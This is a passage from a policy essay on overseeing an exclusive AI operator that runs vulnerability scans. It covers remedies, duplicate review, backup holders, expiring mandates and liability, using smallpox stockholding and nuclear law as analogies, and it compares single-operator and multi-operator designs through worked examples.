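People harmed by an approval need a remedy too. Anyone in Britain who suspects that an authority has wrongly obtained their data can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court, without first proving it. In November 2025 the tribunal heard that MI5 had made several unlawful applications for phone data to identify a former BBC journalist's sources, as Computer Weekly's *Top 10 surveillance journalism and encryption stories of 2025* (2025) reported. A newspaper that suspected an AI operator of scanning its systems would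 need a similar right, because it couldn't see the operator's log.

### Decide some requests twice

Koppl proposed randomly duplicating work in forensic laboratories, and the same check could catch careless or biased reviewers of applications. A second reviewer would repeat only the decision, not the scan, so the check wouldn't create a second list of flaws that someone could steal.

Rechecking a random sample of decisions is likely to detect frequent errors but can easily miss a rare one. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 decisions a year and a second body repeats a random 500 of them. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and the second body recognises every error, the chance that it finds at least one is over 99%. In general, with an error rate of p and a sample of n decisions, this probability is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But if a director approves just one corrupt scan that year, the chance that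 it falls in the sample is only 5%.

The riskiest requests therefore need a second approval every time. In Britain, a judicial commissioner (a current or former judge) must approve any request meant to identify a journalist's source, unless a life is in imminent danger. An AI mandate could require similar approval for scans of newspapers, political parties and courts. Random review would still be useful for other requests, and Houston's laboratory has shown that staff can handle disguised test cases alongside real ones for years.

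### Keep a second source ready

A regulator can suspend the operator without cutting off its users if a second source is ready. The rules for smallpox are a compromise between one holder and many. Doctors eradicated the disease by 1980, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia, still keep the live virus under an international agreement. Probably neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted the other as the only holder.

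The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees both. Since 1999, its expert committee, described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, has overseen all research that uses the live virus. Independent experts are supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. WHO says they usually come after the annual shutdown, when staff have decontaminated the laboratory and visitors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. WHO (2026) published the report of an inspection in Atlanta that ended on 1 May 2026.

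Having only two sites makes inspection manageable, but WHO has little power over the countries that own them. After its 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO asked the CDC for a plan to fix the problems within 30 days and said that the CDC remained responsible for safety. WHO couldn't shut the laboratory or move the virus elsewhere. Its *Biosafety inspection reports* includes no reports from VECTOR between May 2022 and November 2025.

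The limit of two also depends on knowing where the smallpox virus is. Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been* reported that US government staff found forgotten vials in July 2014 while packing up a storage room near Washington. In 2018, Canadian scientists described how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Likewise, a second authorised holder of an AI model would be little help against unauthorised copies.

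For AI, a second organisation could keep an encrypted copy of the model and take over if the regulator suspended the first. This would mean paying for staff and machines that are often idle, and it would roughly double the chance of theft. The second organisation would also need practice, which it could get by doing the random duplicate reviews and running a few real scans each month. The law would have to exempt those scans from the exclusive mandate.

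### Make the mandate expire

An expiry date on the mandate forces lawmakers to reconsider whether the operator still needs its exclusive role. This is especially important in AI, where an open-weight model may match the operator's within months. However, the date also makes the operator's future less certain, so it may hesitate to invest in secure buildings or train staff near the end of its term.

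Expiry dates often pass without taking effect. WHO's member states agreed to destroy the last smallpox virus by June 1999, then extended the deadline to 2002, and then postponed destruction again so that research could continue. Destroying the virus required a fresh decision, so the virus remained while they disagreed. A mandate should instead end unless the legislature votes to renew it.

An expiry date may not be enough to keep a mandate temporary. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 as a ten-year measure to help the young nuclear industry by limiting how much it must pay after an accident. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently until 2065. It has also used renewals to change the terms. In 1975, for example, it began to replace the government's share of the cover with money from the industry. Just before each vote on renewing an AI mandate, an independent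 test of the best lawful alternatives would give legislators more useful evidence than the operator's opinion.

### Make one operator pay

Nuclear law in most countries makes the operator of a plant exclusively liable to the victims of an accident. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, victims only have to show that the accident harmed them to claim from the operator. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether a valve maker or an engineer caused it. American law reaches a similar result by making the plant's insurance cover almost anyone who is liable.

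Making a single operator liable gets victims paid faster and with fewer lawsuits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers were soon paying the living costs of families who had left the area. Having one liable operator also makes insurance cheaper, because suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster.

In exchange, many countries cap what the operator must pay. The American nuclear system provides about $16 billion for one accident, most of which the owners of all the country's reactors would have to contribute afterwards. If an accident caused $64 billion of damage, victims would get a quarter of their losses unless Congress voted for more. A cap also gives the operator less reason to be careful. Suppose an AI operator's liability stops at $1 billion, and better storage would reduce the harm from a leak from $5 billion to $2 billion. The operator would owe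 $1 billion either way, so the better storage would save it nothing.

Unlimited liability doesn't ensure that an operator can pay. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant couldn't pay for the 2011 disaster alone, and the government had to finance compensation that has passed 10 trillion yen. The law also shielded General Electric, which had designed some of the reactors, from victims' claims. If an AI operator alone were liable, the developer could similarly avoid paying for a badly designed model, unless the operator had a right to recover the money from the developer.

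Proving the cause would be harder for AI than for radiation. If a gang attacks a hospital through a flaw on the operator's list, the gang may have stolen the list or found the flaw with an open-weight model. The law could presume that the list had leaked and let the operator use its log to show otherwise. This would help victims, though a careful operator would sometimes pay damages for an attack that didn't use its list.

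### Proposals for a US oversight body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for the strongest AI models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

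In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) support the general idea but think the details of its design will decide whether people trust it. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

Nguyen and colleagues' biggest worry about funding is that companies would pay their own examiners, as banks paid the agencies that overrated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but those members can have conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to write the standards and let companies pay for shared testing equipment. Outside organisations, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would do the testing, but the proposal is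 less clear about who would pay them. Government money isn't automatically neutral either, as IPCO's budget shows, so a levy fixed by law for several years might protect an auditor better than an annual grant.

Companies currently decide, one release at a time, what outside testers may see. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models the company uses only internally, so that the company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This would be a clear improvement, but a company could still break an agreement and argue about it in court. A legal power to demand access, like the one Leveson used, seems safer.

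Handling secrets may be the hardest problem. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for cleared officials. They want these levels in place from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Someone outside the body should also be able to challenge a classification. IPCO's experience suggests that a good deal can be public. Leveson used to send the prime minister sensitive details separately, but the published report for 2024 included everything.

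All of this concerns testing models. The body would need a further power, to inspect individual approvals, before it could audit a single operator.

### One request under two designs

Suppose a hospital wants to scan the software in its drug pumps. The hospital owns the pumps, but another company wrote the software, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to allow the scan.

Under a single operator with these safeguards, the hospital applies to a separate authoriser. The first reviewer refuses because the pump maker hasn't agreed. The published criteria require the hospital only to notify the maker, so it appeals to the independent panel. The panel overturns the refusal within ten days and issues a permit. The host checks that the permit is in the log and starts the model. Afterwards the auditor can compare the permit, the host's record of computing time and the hospital's receipt.

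Suppose three licensed operators share a log, and each decides for itself under the same criteria. Operator A refuses the hospital's request and records why. The hospital may try one more operator, so it goes to B. B reads A's reason, disagrees and runs the scan that week. Either design gives an impostor a second chance, but this one gets the hospital its answer sooner and lets the auditor ask why A and B read the same rule differently.

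| | Single operator | Three licensed operators with a shared log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the auditor can see | Every permit and logged scan, but no other operator's decisions to compare | Every logged request and refusal, and differences between operators |
| What the applicant can contest | A refusal or delay, before the appeal panel | A refusal or delay, by applying to one other operator |
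| What a compromised operator can hide | An unlogged scan, if the host helps or doesn't check | The same, but it holds only its own clients' lists of flaws |

Next, suppose the director of an operator wants to scan a newspaper's email system secretly, as a favour to a minister. If nobody recorded the scan, neither log would show it, but the host's records might. If the permits for March account for 800 hours of computing and the machines ran for 840, the auditor should ask what happened in the other 40. An operator that owned its machines could falsify both numbers, whether or not it had competitors.

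The minister could instead request a scan using a valid permit and a false reason. Under the first design, the minister would have to corrupt both the authoriser and the operator, and the compulsory second decision for newspapers would add another obstacle. Under the second design, the minister would need only one willing operator out of three, unless the licensing rules also sent such requests to an outside judge. But to stop the newspaper from getting its own systems scanned, the minister would have to influence both operators the newspaper was allowed to try.
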